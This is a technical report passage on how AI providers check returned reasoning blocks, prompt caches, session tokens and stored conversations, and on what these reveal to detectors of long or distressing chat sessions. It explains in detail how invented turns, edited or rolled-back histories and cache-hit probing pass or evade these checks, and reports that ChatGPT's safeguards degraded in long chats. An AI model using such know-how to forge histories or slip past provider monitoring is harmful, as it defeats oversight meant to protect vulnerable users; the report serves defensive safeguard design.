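A stateless service doesn't keep the model's reasoning between requests, so the provider sends it to the client. This matters most when the model uses tools. Claude may reason, call a weather service and then wait for the client to return the result in a new request. To finish the reply, it needs the reasoning that led to the call, so Anthropic requires the client to return that reasoning block with the result. Anthropic also recommends returning all blocks on later turns. OpenAI includes encrypted reasoning by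 default whenever it doesn't store the response, as with organisations that have a zero data retention arrangement.

Encryption alone shows that the provider made a block, but not which conversation it belongs to. Until mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks outside the conversation that had produced them, as Green reported in May.

### Anthropic's prefix check, step by step

On models that run the check, Claude can use a returned block only if everything before it is the same as when Claude produced it. The process has five steps:

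1. The client sends the instructions, the tool definitions and the messages so far.
2. Claude reasons and answers. The API returns the reasoning block together with the answer.
3. The client adds the whole reply to its list and sends the list back with the person's next message.
4. The API tests whether each block is intact and whether the instructions, the tools and every earlier message are unchanged. It also tests whether the current model can read the block and, for some models, whether the current account may use it.
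5. If a block fails, the API rejects the request or leaves the block out, depending on the problem.

| Problem | What the API does |
|---|---|
| The block itself is altered, cut short or empty | Rejects the request |
| The instructions, the tools or an earlier message changed | Rejects the request, or drops the affected blocks if the operator has chosen that |
| The current model can't read the block | Drops the block without an error |
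| An unlinked account produced the block (some models only) | Drops the block without an error |

A change affects only the blocks that come after it. If the client rewords message 21 of the forty-message chat but keeps everything that followed, the blocks in the first 20 replies still pass and those in the other 19 fail.

According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error message can identify what changed, such as the instructions, the tool list or the first message that differs. A provider can check for changes without storing the conversation. It calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the prefix does, and puts it inside the encrypted block. When the block returns, the provider recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two. A single fingerprint would show only that something had changed, so if Anthropic works this way, it presumably uses a finer record, such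 as one fingerprint per message, to find the first difference.

Operators can set the API to drop the affected blocks instead of rejecting the request. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because losing the reasoning can make Claude generate many more tokens. The response lists the dropped blocks. The changed history still reaches the model, which answers without the earlier reasoning. This protects the reasoning, but a request can get a normal answer even though its history failed the check.

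The account rule applies to Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic defines an account as the organisation on its own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the project on the version of Claude that Google manages. In each case, the account usually identifies the operator, not the person typing.

### Which requests get the check, and why

Anthropic launched the check with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for accounts created on or after August 31. It has since extended the check to other models, and the check now covers every account on the newest two.

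| Model | Accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Checked | Not checked |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and earlier models | Not checked | Not checked |

It is less clear whether Mythos 5.1 runs the check. Anthropic wrote in September that it didn't, but the company's current documentation lists it among the models that do.

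The company applied the check to new accounts first because it sees the highest concentration of abuse there. That choice is awkward for a detector of long sessions, because an established companionship app that runs Opus 5.5 on an account from 2025 doesn't get the check.

Coverage can also depend on which provider serves a request. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that this is true of enforcement for Fable 5.1.

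Anthropic is worried about distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output, especially its reasoning. A model trained this way can gain capabilities without Claude's safeguards. The company says that altering earlier turns is a common technique in large distillation campaigns, some of which use thousands of fake accounts. The account rule also protects privacy, because a leaked transcript may contain encrypted reasoning about someone's private affairs. Preventing distillation and protecting privacy don't depend on whether the user messages describe real events.

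### Ordinary reasons for a failed check

A failed check usually means that the prefix has changed, but rarely that anyone meant to deceive the provider. An app may insert a reminder for one turn and remove it on the next, or rebuild its instructions for every request. Client-side compaction also causes the check to fail if it replaces old messages with a summary but keeps recent replies with their reasoning blocks.

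An app can take its list of tools from an outside server through the Model Context Protocol, and that server may update the list during a conversation even if the operator hasn't deliberately changed anything. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, such an update counts as an edit for blocks from Fable 5.2, but not for blocks from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

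The check also affects how an operator can tell a model the time. If the operator puts the current time in the instructions, they change with each request and every earlier block fails the check. The operator can avoid this by adding the time as a new message. Once a reasoning block follows that message, the check covers it too, and the client can't change the time without being detected. The time may still have been wrong when the operator first sent it.

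A provider's own faults can also make genuine blocks fail. In January 2026, months before the prefix check existed, users of Claude began getting invalid-signature errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) traced the problem to conversations that moved between Anthropic's API and the versions of Claude hosted by Amazon and Google. Anthropic fixed the problem for new requests within hours, but warned that replies from an eight-hour period might still cause errors if a client later sent them to a different platform. A detector that treated every invalid signature as tampering would have raised false alarms about these clients.

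### What Google and OpenAI ask for

Google's equivalent covers much less of an ordinary conversation. Google's *Thought Signatures* (April 2026 version) describes encrypted representations of a Gemini model's reasoning, which the client should send back in the exact position where it received them. For Gemini 3 models, the API requires this only for tool calls in the current turn, which begins with the user's most recent ordinary message.

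In Google's example, someone asks the model to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. The model makes two tool calls, and each comes with a signature. While the model is still working on the task, the client must return both signatures or the request fails. Once the person sends another message, a new turn begins and the API no longer validates either signature.

Google also attaches signatures to plain text replies and recommends returning them, but a request without them still succeeds. A long chat that uses no tools would therefore go through without any validated signatures. Google lets developers bring in histories from other models, although it strongly discourages adding tool calls that Gemini didn't make. Even a successful validation doesn't show that all the tool calls in the current turn came from Gemini.

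OpenAI gives developers a similar instruction to Anthropic's. As of November 2026, its guide to conversation state tells developers who send reasoning back to preserve the history that produced it, and refers them to a section headed "Keep the prefix unchanged" on how edits affect reasoning. A detector can't assume from this instruction that a particular request has passed a test.

OpenAI's reasoning blocks also work only within one model family, so GPT-5.6 models can share reasoning with each other but not with GPT-5.5. If a conversation switches families, OpenAI leaves the incompatible reasoning out of the model's input.

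### What a passed check shows

Call the prefix that the API received when Claude made a block *P*, and the prefix that arrives with the block now *P*′. A passed check shows that

*P*′ = *P*.

If a signed reasoning block passes the check, the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude made the block. The check compares the client's current account of the conversation with its earlier one, so it can show that the client has been consistent, but not that the earlier account was true.

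Each valid block also shows that the model really ran at that point in the conversation. Let *G* be the number of replies in the request that contain at least one valid block, and *R* the number of replies that the model has generated in the conversation. Then

*G* ≤ *R*.

The provider has to count replies rather than blocks, because one reply can contain several blocks. A model that uses tools may reason again after each tool result, and some Claude models also return short progress notes as separate blocks. The same block can't count towards two replies, because it passes verification only when it follows its original prefix.

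Suppose 27 of the 39 replies in the last request of the forty-message chat contain a valid block. Then the model has generated at least 27 replies in this conversation, so the client must have sent at least 27 earlier requests. Nobody could have invented the whole history and sent it once, but a script could have sent one message at a time and waited for each answer.

The check also provides evidence of the order in which the model produced the blocks. Anthropic's API can return an error when an earlier block is missing or out of place, which indicates that the prefix of a later block includes the blocks before it. If so, the model must have produced them one after another. At 300 tokens of reasoning per reply and 100 tokens a second, the 27 replies took at least 81 seconds. Unlike the earlier estimate of writing time, this minimum doesn't depend on assuming that the model wrote the replies.

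The number of genuine replies may be much higher than *G*, because they often have no usable block. Claude skips reasoning when it judges a request simple enough to answer directly. Operators can turn reasoning off on Haiku 5.5. On Sonnet 5.5, they can turn off the reasoning before an answer, which leaves only text in a chat without tools. Clients may also leave out older blocks when no tools are involved.

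Switching models also lowers the number of usable blocks. Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1, so if a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, Opus answers without the earlier reasoning. The blocks become usable again if the conversation returns to Fable 5.1. The count can therefore fall and rise again during an ordinary conversation.

Valid blocks may be especially scarce in the conversations that matter most for wellbeing. A short message such as "I still can't sleep" may not trigger any reasoning, and a companionship app has good reason to turn reasoning off to save money. Coding agents reason often and use many tools, so their histories probably contain far more blocks, even though the user may not have typed anything for an hour.

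### What a passed check leaves open

The check can't confirm turns that came before Claude's first real reply. If the first request already contains ten invented exchanges, that reply comes with a block whose prefix includes all of them. From then on, the block passes as long as the invented exchanges stay the same. The check would treat ten real exchanges from another company's model the same way.

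Signed reasoning blocks also can't show whether messages have been removed from the end of the history, because each block depends only on what came before it. A client can therefore present an earlier but genuine state of a conversation as the latest one without causing a mismatch. This is called rollback, and it can happen innocently, for instance when a phone restores an app from a backup. To detect it, the provider would need some record that a later state existed.

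The documented check also doesn't show when the provider made each block. A provider could issue a token that records the time and a turn count, but the documented check doesn't include one.

The blocks show that certain words were in a request and, on some models, that the request came from the same account or a linked one. They don't identify who wrote the user messages, since two people using the same operator's app could share a conversation without affecting any of the blocks.

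The visible reply comes after its reasoning block, so that block's prefix doesn't include it. The next block covers the reply as it appeared in the next request. A valid block therefore shows that the model produced some reasoning at that point, but it doesn't verify the words the person read. Microsoft has proposed that providers sign the conversation history itself, which would cover the replies too.

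Watermarking could help with this last gap. Anthropic says text from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 carries a watermark, so it may be able to recognise some replies as its own. But a watermark alone wouldn't show that a reply came from this conversation, or that the person ever saw it.

### An edit, a branch, a cut and a seeded start

In the five-hour example, the person reworded message 21 after sending 40 messages. Suppose every reply in that session contained a reasoning block, and the operator's model and account had the check. The table shows what happens in this case and three others.

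| Operation | Result of the check | What the provider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reword message 21 and continue from there | The blocks in all 20 earlier replies pass | The model generated at least 20 replies |
| Start a second thread after the first reply | The block in that reply passes | The model generated at least one reply |
| Cut the last full request to 19 messages | The blocks in all nine remaining replies fail | Something before them changed or is missing |
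| Start with ten invented exchanges, then chat | The invented replies have no blocks, and those in later replies pass | The opening hasn't changed since the client first sent it |

The weakness is clearest after the edit. The request omits the whole abandoned branch, including the message about not having slept for two days, yet every block in the request is valid. By the last request of the session, the provider can be sure that the model generated at least 39 replies. The model actually generated 69, including 20 on the abandoned branch and 10 that the person rejected by regenerating.

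In the prototype by Barry and Hines, a model rewrites earlier questions and answers throughout a conversation. If a client did this and kept the original reasoning blocks, every block after the first changed message would fail the signature check. A history rewritten this way therefore looks suspicious, while one that continues from an earlier point does not, even though both can hide the same alarming message.

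The check gives a per-request detector the most information when the app has cut earlier messages. Without the check, a request with ten user messages could come from a chat that had just begun. If nine reasoning blocks in that request fail because their prefix has changed, the model worked from a different history before, probably a longer one. The provider can't tell from the failure alone how many messages the app removed.

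The detector gets this information only if the client still sends the blocks. An app that routinely shortens its histories may omit the blocks, leaving nothing to check. OpenRouter notes that the simplest form of compaction, which sends one summary and the person's new message, never causes a mismatch. Anthropic's own automatic compaction and context editing don't cause one either, so a passed check doesn't mean the model received the full conversation.

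### Use in safety detection

None of the documentation cited here says that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI uses these results to judge whether someone is in a long or worsening session. Anthropic discusses its check in connection with distillation, privacy and prompt caching. But it tells operators which blocks it dropped and why, so an operator could pass that information to its own detector.

The results could help reduce false alarms. Every request from the counselling app described earlier includes a worked example with a suicidal message. The invented replies in that example have no reasoning blocks, while the model's real replies may have them. From the second turn onwards, a detector could treat the text before the first valid block as weaker evidence about the current user than the text after it. This wouldn't help with the first request, which has no blocks even when everything in it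 is real.

A genuine conversation can also have no reasoning blocks in its early turns. Someone may have described their distress in the first few messages, received replies the model wrote without reasoning, and then asked a harder question that produced the first block. If the detector discounted the opening, it would ignore the most important thing that person wrote. A provider could reasonably treat missing blocks as a reason to look more closely before alerting anyone, but the model still has to respond to every message in the request.

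## Can a provider recognise a continuing session without storing the conversation?

Many chats contain few usable reasoning blocks, but providers can also recognise a conversation they have processed before in another way. To save computation, they store some of the model's intermediate work for a few minutes or hours and look it up by a fingerprint of the text. This works even if the model never reasons before it answers. However, the records expire quickly, and they show only that a text has come back, not how long someone has been writing.

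### How a cache recognises a prefix

A model calculates intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. Each token's results depend only on the text up to that point, so if a new request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the results it saved for that text and process only the rest. This is called prompt caching. If the saved results are missing, the provider calculates them again.

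To find a match, the serving software vLLM divides the text into blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default, and calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, for each block. As vLLM's *prefix caching* explains, each block's hash also includes the hash of the block before it. If *b*ₖ is block number *k*, then

*h*ₖ = hash(*h*ₖ₋₁, *b*ₖ).

Changing one word in the third block changes that block's hash and every later hash, so a single matching hash shows that everything up to that point is the same.

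Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a similar cumulative hash, which covers the tools, then the instructions, then the messages. The API saves a cache entry only where the client places a marker, but the client can set the marker to move automatically to the end of each new request. On the next request, the API searches backwards from the end, through at most 20 positions, for an entry it saved during an earlier request.

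In the forty-message chat, the request for message 39 leaves a cache entry that covers 77 messages. The request for message 40 begins with the same 77 messages and adds a reply and a new user message. The provider can read 11,550 of this request's 11,850 tokens from the cache and has to process only the other 300.

### What a match shows

A match of that length shows that the provider recently processed the same 77 messages for the same organisation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shares caches between organisations.

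A shorter match may cover only the operator's instructions, which all of that operator's users share. In two production traces of AI agents, *SMetric* (2026) attributes more than 65% of cache reuse to earlier turns of the same session and 18–20% to shared instructions. *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* (2026) reports a higher same-session share for ordinary chat, with 99.28% of reused blocks in one set of traces coming from the same session.

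The overall rate of reuse can hide this difference. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 workloads and found potential reuse of 74% in WildChat and 71% in a set of questions about documents. The reuse in WildChat came mostly from a conversation's own history, while the reuse in the document questions came mostly from text shared between sessions. A detector therefore needs the position in the request where the match ends. Even a match that reaches the messages may not indicate a continuing session, because the counselling app's worked example with a suicidal message would match for every user.

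A match doesn't prove that the model replied, either. Anthropic lets clients set the maximum output to zero, which loads a prompt into the cache without generating anything. A client could load 77 invented messages this way, and its next request would match all of them.

The cache could help a detector recognise regenerated replies, which it can't do from one request alone. When someone asks for another reply to the same message, the entire request can match cached text, whereas an ordinary continuation has new text at the end. A request resent by a client after a network failure would look the same as a request for another reply.

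Going back to an earlier point is harder to detect. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a rewound conversation matches the entry from that earlier turn, which later turns have kept from expiring. When the person in the five-hour example rewords message 21, the match ends at message 20, as it would if they had never written the other 20 messages. A provider could search for any remaining entries from the abandoned branch, but they expire once nobody uses that branch.

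### Why a miss proves nothing

The entries don't last long, especially compared with a session of several hours.

| Provider and models | Lifetime of a cache entry |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | 5 minutes, restarted by each use |
| Anthropic, at a higher price | 1 hour, restarted by each use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | Typically about 30 minutes, at most 24 hours |
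| OpenAI, other earlier models | Typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |

Google's *Context caching* says automatic caching is on by default for Gemini 2.5 and newer models, but Google doesn't guarantee that it will save money.

Anthropic starts the timer when a request begins, so if a reply takes four minutes, the person has about one minute to answer before a five-minute cache entry expires. Many people take longer. In a chat trace from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues found that a five-minute timer would keep 73% of the reuse within sessions, and a one-minute timer only 22%. The trace covers two hours, so it can't include anyone who came back after a long break.

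A continuing conversation can miss the cache even when nobody has paused. The newest Claude models cache only prompts of at least 512 tokens, and some older ones need 4,096. If each message is 150 tokens and there are no instructions, a chat reaches the 512-token minimum with its third request and the 4,096-token minimum with its fifteenth. A miss can also occur because the operator switched models, put the current time in its instructions or compacted the history. On Anthropic's API, the operator may never have turned caching on.

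The way a provider routes requests can also cause a miss. OpenAI keeps entries on individual machines and sends some requests to other machines when traffic is heavy. Nixon and colleagues found that the platform they studied also spread one user's requests across many machines at busy times. A detector that treated each miss as a new session would split many long sessions into short ones.

Operators have a good reason to leave histories unchanged, because cached input on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 2.5% of the normal price. Cache matches are therefore common in well-run apps, but the client can also detect them from the lower price and faster response. OpenAI warns of "cache-hit probing", where someone sends guessed text and watches for a match to learn whether another user has sent it. To defend against this, an operator can give each customer a separate cache key. A match under that key also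 shows that both requests carried the same customer's label, although the operator decides who gets which label.

### Comparing a request with the previous one

Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes a tool that compares two requests, whether or not the cache matched. The client adds a field to each request and names the previous response by its ID. The API calculates a fingerprint of the new request, compares it with the one stored for the named response and reports the first difference.

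| Report | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No difference | The new request only adds to the old one, as far as the API compared them |
| Model, instructions or tools changed | The named part differs |
| Messages changed | The client altered, reordered or removed an earlier message |
| Previous response not found | The API has no fingerprint to compare, which isn't evidence of a change |

The tool reports only the earliest difference, so a new timestamp in the instructions can hide an edit to the messages. In very long conversations, it may be unable to locate a change.

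The fingerprints consist of hashes and estimated token counts. Anthropic deletes them after a short, unspecified period and stores none for requests that omit the field. Customers with zero data retention can use the tool, except with what Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic briefly keeps these customers' fingerprints but doesn't store their prompts or the replies. A provider can therefore tell whether two requests belong together without keeping the text of either.

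Anthropic also promises not to use the fingerprints for any other purpose, which appears to rule out using them for its own safety detection. But the operator receives the report and could pass it to a detector.

The result depends on which response the client names. If the person rewords message 21 and the client names the reply to message 40, the tool returns "messages changed". If the client names the reply to message 20 instead, and the fingerprint hasn't expired, the tool finds no difference, because the new request only adds to the one that produced that reply.

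### What linked serving traces show

Serving traces indicate roughly how many turns a provider would have to link, and how far apart those turns are. In Wang and colleagues' Alibaba study, described earlier, about half of first turns led to another turn, compared with about 80% of later ones. The 10% of users with the longest conversations averaged about nine times as many turns as users overall.

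*ServeGen* (2025), another study of Alibaba's traffic, found 57,205 multi-turn conversations in 12 hours of requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The linking was inexact, partly because the logging system could alter messages and partly because some conversations began or ended outside the 12 hours. The table adds three of the datasets that Chen and colleagues analysed: WildChat, the chat trace BurstGPT and the coding trace TraceLab.

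| Records | Turns per conversation | Time between turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba chatbot | Median 1, 90th percentile 5, longest 232 | 80% of cache reuse within 10 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mean 3.5, multi-turn conversations only | Mostly around 100 seconds, with a very long tail |
| WildChat | Mean 2.3, 99th percentile 14 | Not given |
| BurstGPT | Mean 4.2 | Not given |
| TraceLab | Median 17, mean 83 | Under a minute for 88% of calls |

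By these figures, a chat with forty user messages is rare. A method that links most requests correctly may still fail on the few conversations that a long-session detector needs to follow, because each extra turn is another chance to lose the link.

Nixon and colleagues had to reconstruct conversations without identifiers. For each new request, they searched the user's last ten unmatched requests for those that went to the same model and had a combined input and output shorter than the new input, then chose the closest fit. This works when a history only grows. After the edit in the five-hour example, the new request has 6,150 tokens, while each of the ten requests before it had at least 9,150. The method would therefore record the reworded message as the start of a new conversation.

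In the same study, 99% of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 15 minutes. About half arrived within a tenth of a second, presumably sent by software, so the figure may be a poor guide to how long people pause.

Matching requests by their text handles edits better. Chen and colleagues ran 50 research tasks in which an AI agent delegates work to others, and linked each request to the longest earlier exchange that the request repeated unchanged at its start. This recovered about 33 separate message histories per task. The same rule would link the request with the reworded message 21 to the exchange that ended with the reply to message 20, which would identify the branch.

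A provider could apply this rule to chained hashes instead of text. One 32-byte hash for each of the 70 requests in the five-hour session would take about 2 kilobytes. The method would still fail if the app removed the start of the history, because no earlier exchange would match.

### A session token that the client carries

The provider could also give the client a small signed record of the session to send back with the next request. No provider's documentation cited here describes a deployed version, so the following design is an illustration. The token contains:

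- a random session number;
- the time when the session started;
- the time of the latest turn;
- the number of turns so far, *k*;
- a hash of the history, *H*ₖ.

The server also adds a tag calculated from all five fields and a secret key, so that the client can't change them. If *m*ₖ is the user message and reply of turn *k*, and *H*₀ is a fixed starting value, then

*H*ₖ = hash(*H*ₖ₋₁, *m*ₖ).

The exchange then has four steps:

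1. The client sends the history, the new message and the token.
2. The server checks the tag, recalculates *H*ₖ from the history and compares it with the token.
3. The model answers.
4. The server adds the new turn to the hash, raises the count, updates the latest time and returns a new token.

The token fits in 100 bytes: 16 for the session number, 8 for each timestamp, 4 for the count, and 32 each for the hash and the tag. The history hash should also use the secret key. Otherwise, someone who obtained a token could test guesses about a short conversation.

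Unlike a reasoning block, this token exists for every turn and covers the reply that the person read. Its timestamps also come from the provider's clock, so they are much better evidence than timestamps written by the operator.

### Testing the token

Setting aside the regenerated replies for now, suppose the person in the five-hour example finishes turn 20 at 20:55 and turn 40 at 23:00, then rewords message 21 at 23:05. The table compares a server that stores nothing with one that stores the latest count for each session.

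| What the client sends | Server that stores nothing | Server that remembers the latest count |
|---|---|---|
| An honest message 41 and the latest token | Accepts it and knows the start, latest time and count | The same |
| The edited history and the token from turn 40 | Finds that the history doesn't match | The same |
| The edited history and the token from turn 20 | Accepts it as a continuation of turn 20 | Detects that the session had reached turn 40 |
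| A history without a token | Can't link it to a session | The same |
| A new chat without a token | Treats it as a first request | The same |

When a client continues a session honestly, the token shows, for example, that the session began at 20:00, has had 40 turns and was last active five minutes ago. If someone has been returning to the same thread since spring, its start time will be in spring, so the token also needs a field for the start of the current sitting. The server could reset that field after any gap of, say, 30 minutes.

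If a person edits a 40-turn conversation and the new request contains only 20 turns, the token from turn 40 still has a valid tag, but its hash doesn't match those turns. The token's count and times are still genuine, so they show that 40 turns took place in some session. The mismatched hash shows that this history isn't the one the server last processed. If the client also sends the token from turn 20, that token's matching hash and the session number shared by both tokens confirm that the person branched off at turn 20.

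The hash also fails if the app cuts the history to 19 messages, but the count and start time are still available, and a detector of long sessions needs those most. The server should trust them less when the hash fails, because the client could have attached a token from a different conversation.

If the client rolls back the session by sending only the token from turn 20, every check passes. The server then treats the person as having been away for more than two hours, when they wrote 20 messages in that time, including the one about not having slept. It also resets the field for the current sitting, so a three-hour session appears to have just restarted.

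An honest app could cause this by accident. If it stores each token next to the reply it came with, it will send an old token whenever someone edits an earlier message. Regenerating a reply also rolls the session back by one turn.

The server can detect that a request contains 79 messages and no token, but it can't determine whether the client discarded the token, imported the chat from another company or wrote the history as an example. Refusing all such requests would block ordinary uses of imported and invented turns.

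### Why detecting rollback requires memory

A stronger signature wouldn't solve the rollback problem, because the old token is genuine. Two people might have identical conversations up to turn 20. One closes the app at 20:55 and comes back at 23:05. The other keeps writing until 23:00, then goes back to turn 20. If both send the same message with the token from turn 20 at 23:05, the server receives identical requests, so any test that uses only the request must give the same answer for both.

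The server therefore has to store something from after turn 20, but a session number and a count are enough. Together they take up 20 bytes, so ten million sessions would need about 200 megabytes. When the token from turn 20 arrives, the server compares it with the stored count of 40 and detects the rollback. The comparison doesn't show whether the person edited a message, restored a backup or continued the chat on a second device.

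The server should number the next turn 41, not 21. Otherwise, the new branch would eventually reach turn 40, and the abandoned token with that number would pass the count check again. With this numbering, and with regenerated replies included, the token in the last request of the five-hour session would show 69 earlier turns, which is the number of replies the model had written by then. A server that stored nothing would count only the 39 on the active path.

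This problem is already familiar in Web security. TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts much of the Web's traffic, lets a server give a browser a ticket for resuming a connection later. RFC 8446, the 2018 standard edited by Eric Rescorla, allows the ticket to be either an encrypted record that the server can check without storing anything or a key to an entry in the server's database. The browser can send data with the ticket in its first message, and an attacker who copies that message can resend it.

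The simplest defence against replay in RFC 8446 is to accept each ticket only once. The server keeps a database of unused tickets and deletes each one when a browser uses it. Alternatively, it can store recent opening messages to detect repeats and reject any message that is too old, which limits how much it stores. Both defences require the server to keep data between requests, and an encrypted ticket alone doesn't prevent replay.

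Memory is harder to share across many machines. RFC 8446 requires each server instance to accept the same early data at most once, so an attacker who replays it may still succeed once per instance. A chat provider would face a similar difficulty if different machines handled successive turns, because each machine would need the latest count, and sharing it takes coordination that stateless serving avoids.

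If a browser presents a ticket that the server doesn't recognise, the two set up a new connection, as they would on a first visit. A provider that uses session tokens must likewise accept requests without one, because a new user has no token. Someone who opens a new chat after five hours sends a request with no token and no history. Even if the provider remembers the latest count for the old session, it can't look up that count, because the request contains no session number. To connect the new chat with the old one, the provider would need to recognise the person or their account.

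## What does stored session state add, and what does it still miss?

A chat app with a login can link that new chat to the old one because both belong to the same account. Apps such as ChatGPT keep people's threads on their own servers, and OpenAI and Google offer developers similar storage through their APIs. Storage can supply most of what a single request leaves out. But developers can write invented turns into a stored conversation, and a provider can store months of warnings without acting on them.

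### What OpenAI and Google store

OpenAI's API has two ways to keep a conversation on the server. With response chaining, the client sends only the new message and the ID of the previous response, and the server retrieves the earlier turns. With the Conversations API, the developer creates a conversation object, which has a permanent ID and holds a running list of messages, tool calls and tool results. OpenAI says an app can reuse the same object across sessions and devices.

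Google's *Interactions API* works much like response chaining. Each interaction is one complete turn, and the next request includes the previous interaction's ID. In July 2026 the API was still in beta, and Google recommended it for new projects but advised developers to keep production apps on its older, stateless API.

| What the provider stores | Stored by default | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI response | Yes | 30 days |
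| OpenAI conversation object | Yes, once a developer creates it | Until someone deletes it |
| Google interaction, paid tier | Yes | 55 days |
| Google interaction, free tier | Yes | 1 day |

OpenAI's data controls guide gives the first period as "at least 30 days", so 30 days may be a minimum. If a response belongs to a conversation object, its contents have no 30-day limit.

Developers can turn storage off for individual OpenAI responses and Google interactions, but a client can't use an unstored Google interaction's ID to continue from it. OpenAI never stores responses this way for customers with zero data retention. Conversation objects aren't eligible for zero data retention, so they may keep their contents even for those customers.

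OpenAI also keeps abuse monitoring logs, by default for up to 30 days, which can include prompts, replies and classifier outputs. These logs cover Chat Completions too, so OpenAI may have the data a session detector needs even when the API keeps no memory between requests. It would still have to work out which requests belong to the same session.

Each user of ChatGPT's Team plan decides whether to keep their conversations, while administrators decide for the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

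### What storage adds to the five-hour session

If the app in the five-hour example uses response chaining with the default settings, OpenAI stores 70 responses, one for each request. It can date each response by its own clock and knows which earlier response each request continued from.

These links show every point where the person went back. If two requests continue from the same response with the same new message, the person probably asked for another reply. If the new messages differ, the person reworded the message or started a branch. Both versions of message 21 continue from the reply to message 20, so the server can find the original version and everything that followed it.

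| Fact about the session | Last full request alone | All stored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Unknown | 20:00 |
| User messages | 40 visible | 60 sent |
| Earlier replies | 39 visible | 69 generated |
| Replies rejected by regenerating | None visible | 10 |
| Messages on the abandoned branch | None visible | 20, including the one about not having slept |

The detector has to search the stored responses to get this information. When a client continues from a response, the server gives the model only the turns that led to that response, so a detector that runs only on the assembled input would still miss the sentence about sleep.

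Timestamps also let ordinary code divide a thread into sittings. They don't show what happened between messages, when the person may have been reading a reply or making dinner. A chat app could detect a little more, such as whether its window was open.

Stored classifier scores let a detector compare this week's scores with last month's. Without them, the provider would have to keep the messages and score them again.

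ChatGPT can use the account to find a pattern across several chats, but an API provider depends on the operator's labels. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* lets the operator attach a safety identifier to a conversation object, and Microsoft's *Create conversation items*, which documents a compatible API, describes a similar optional field. Storing chats makes these labels more useful because the provider has more chats to connect, but it doesn't verify that the labels are correct.

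### Why a stored conversation may not be genuine

A conversation object can contain turns that never took place. According to *Create a conversation*, a developer can supply up to 20 items when creating one, including messages with the assistant role. OpenAI's reference says that such messages "are presumed to have been generated by the model" but describes no check. Developers can also add up to 20 items at a time to an existing conversation, so two calls are enough to store 40 invented messages. The person's first real message is then stored under the same ID.

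Other companies have copied this design. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI compatible* describes a version that accepts initial messages from the developer, and Microsoft's version lets developers add output messages, which normally hold a model's replies. Developers can also delete single items from a stored OpenAI conversation, so they can remove an alarming message from it just as they can from a resent history.

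Developers have honest reasons to use these functions, such as importing old chats or letting people edit messages. To reword message 21 in the five-hour example, the app could create a new conversation object and copy in the first 20 user messages and their replies, which takes two batches of 20 items. The replies are genuine, but they now reach OpenAI as text that the developer supplied. If the person makes this edit at 23:05, all 40 messages arrive then, although the exchange began three hours earlier. The abandoned branch stays in the old object, and the provider may have nothing that connects the two objects.

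A provider knows which replies its own model generated, so it could solve part of this problem by recording each message's origin in one extra field. The message fields in OpenAI's reference include a role and a status but no origin, although OpenAI may track this internally. Chats stored on the provider's own servers would then not need signed reasoning blocks or session tokens to show which replies are genuine.

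But recording the origin wouldn't verify the user messages, since the operator may have rewritten what the person typed, or a script may have sent the messages.

Clients have a harder time inserting fake history into chained responses, because each stored reply comes from the model. But the first request in a chain can contain an entirely invented history, just as a stateless request can. The client can later fork the chain by sending an older response's ID, or leave it by sending no ID.

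The provider also has to rely on the client's transcript, as it would with Chat Completions, when stored state is lost. In one OpenAI mode, the client keeps a connection open and the server holds recent responses in memory. If the server can't find the response that a client names, OpenAI tells developers in its guide to drop the response ID and send the full context again.

Even a complete chain may not contain everything the model read. In both OpenAI's chaining and Google's interactions, the main instructions apply only to the request that supplies them. An operator could therefore change them between two turns and switch a chatbot from tutor to romantic partner. A detector that reads only the messages would find an abrupt change in the replies but not the instruction that explains it.

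### OpenAI's record on long chats

ChatGPT has most of what a per-request detector lacks, including accounts, stored threads and a session clock. OpenAI began using that clock in August 2025, when it introduced "gentle reminders during long sessions" to encourage people to take breaks. Such a reminder needs only elapsed time, so it works whatever the person is talking about.

Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expressed intent, but give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules after many more messages. Storage alone doesn't fix this problem, because the risk comes from the length of the conversation the model is reading, not from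 missing history. *DelusionEval* later measured a similar effect.

According to the same post, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another. OpenAI had the earlier chat on its servers, but the model answering the new one might not have that statement in its context.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025)). In October it updated ChatGPT's default model and reported a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed the new model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. By February 2026, the company was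 developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)).

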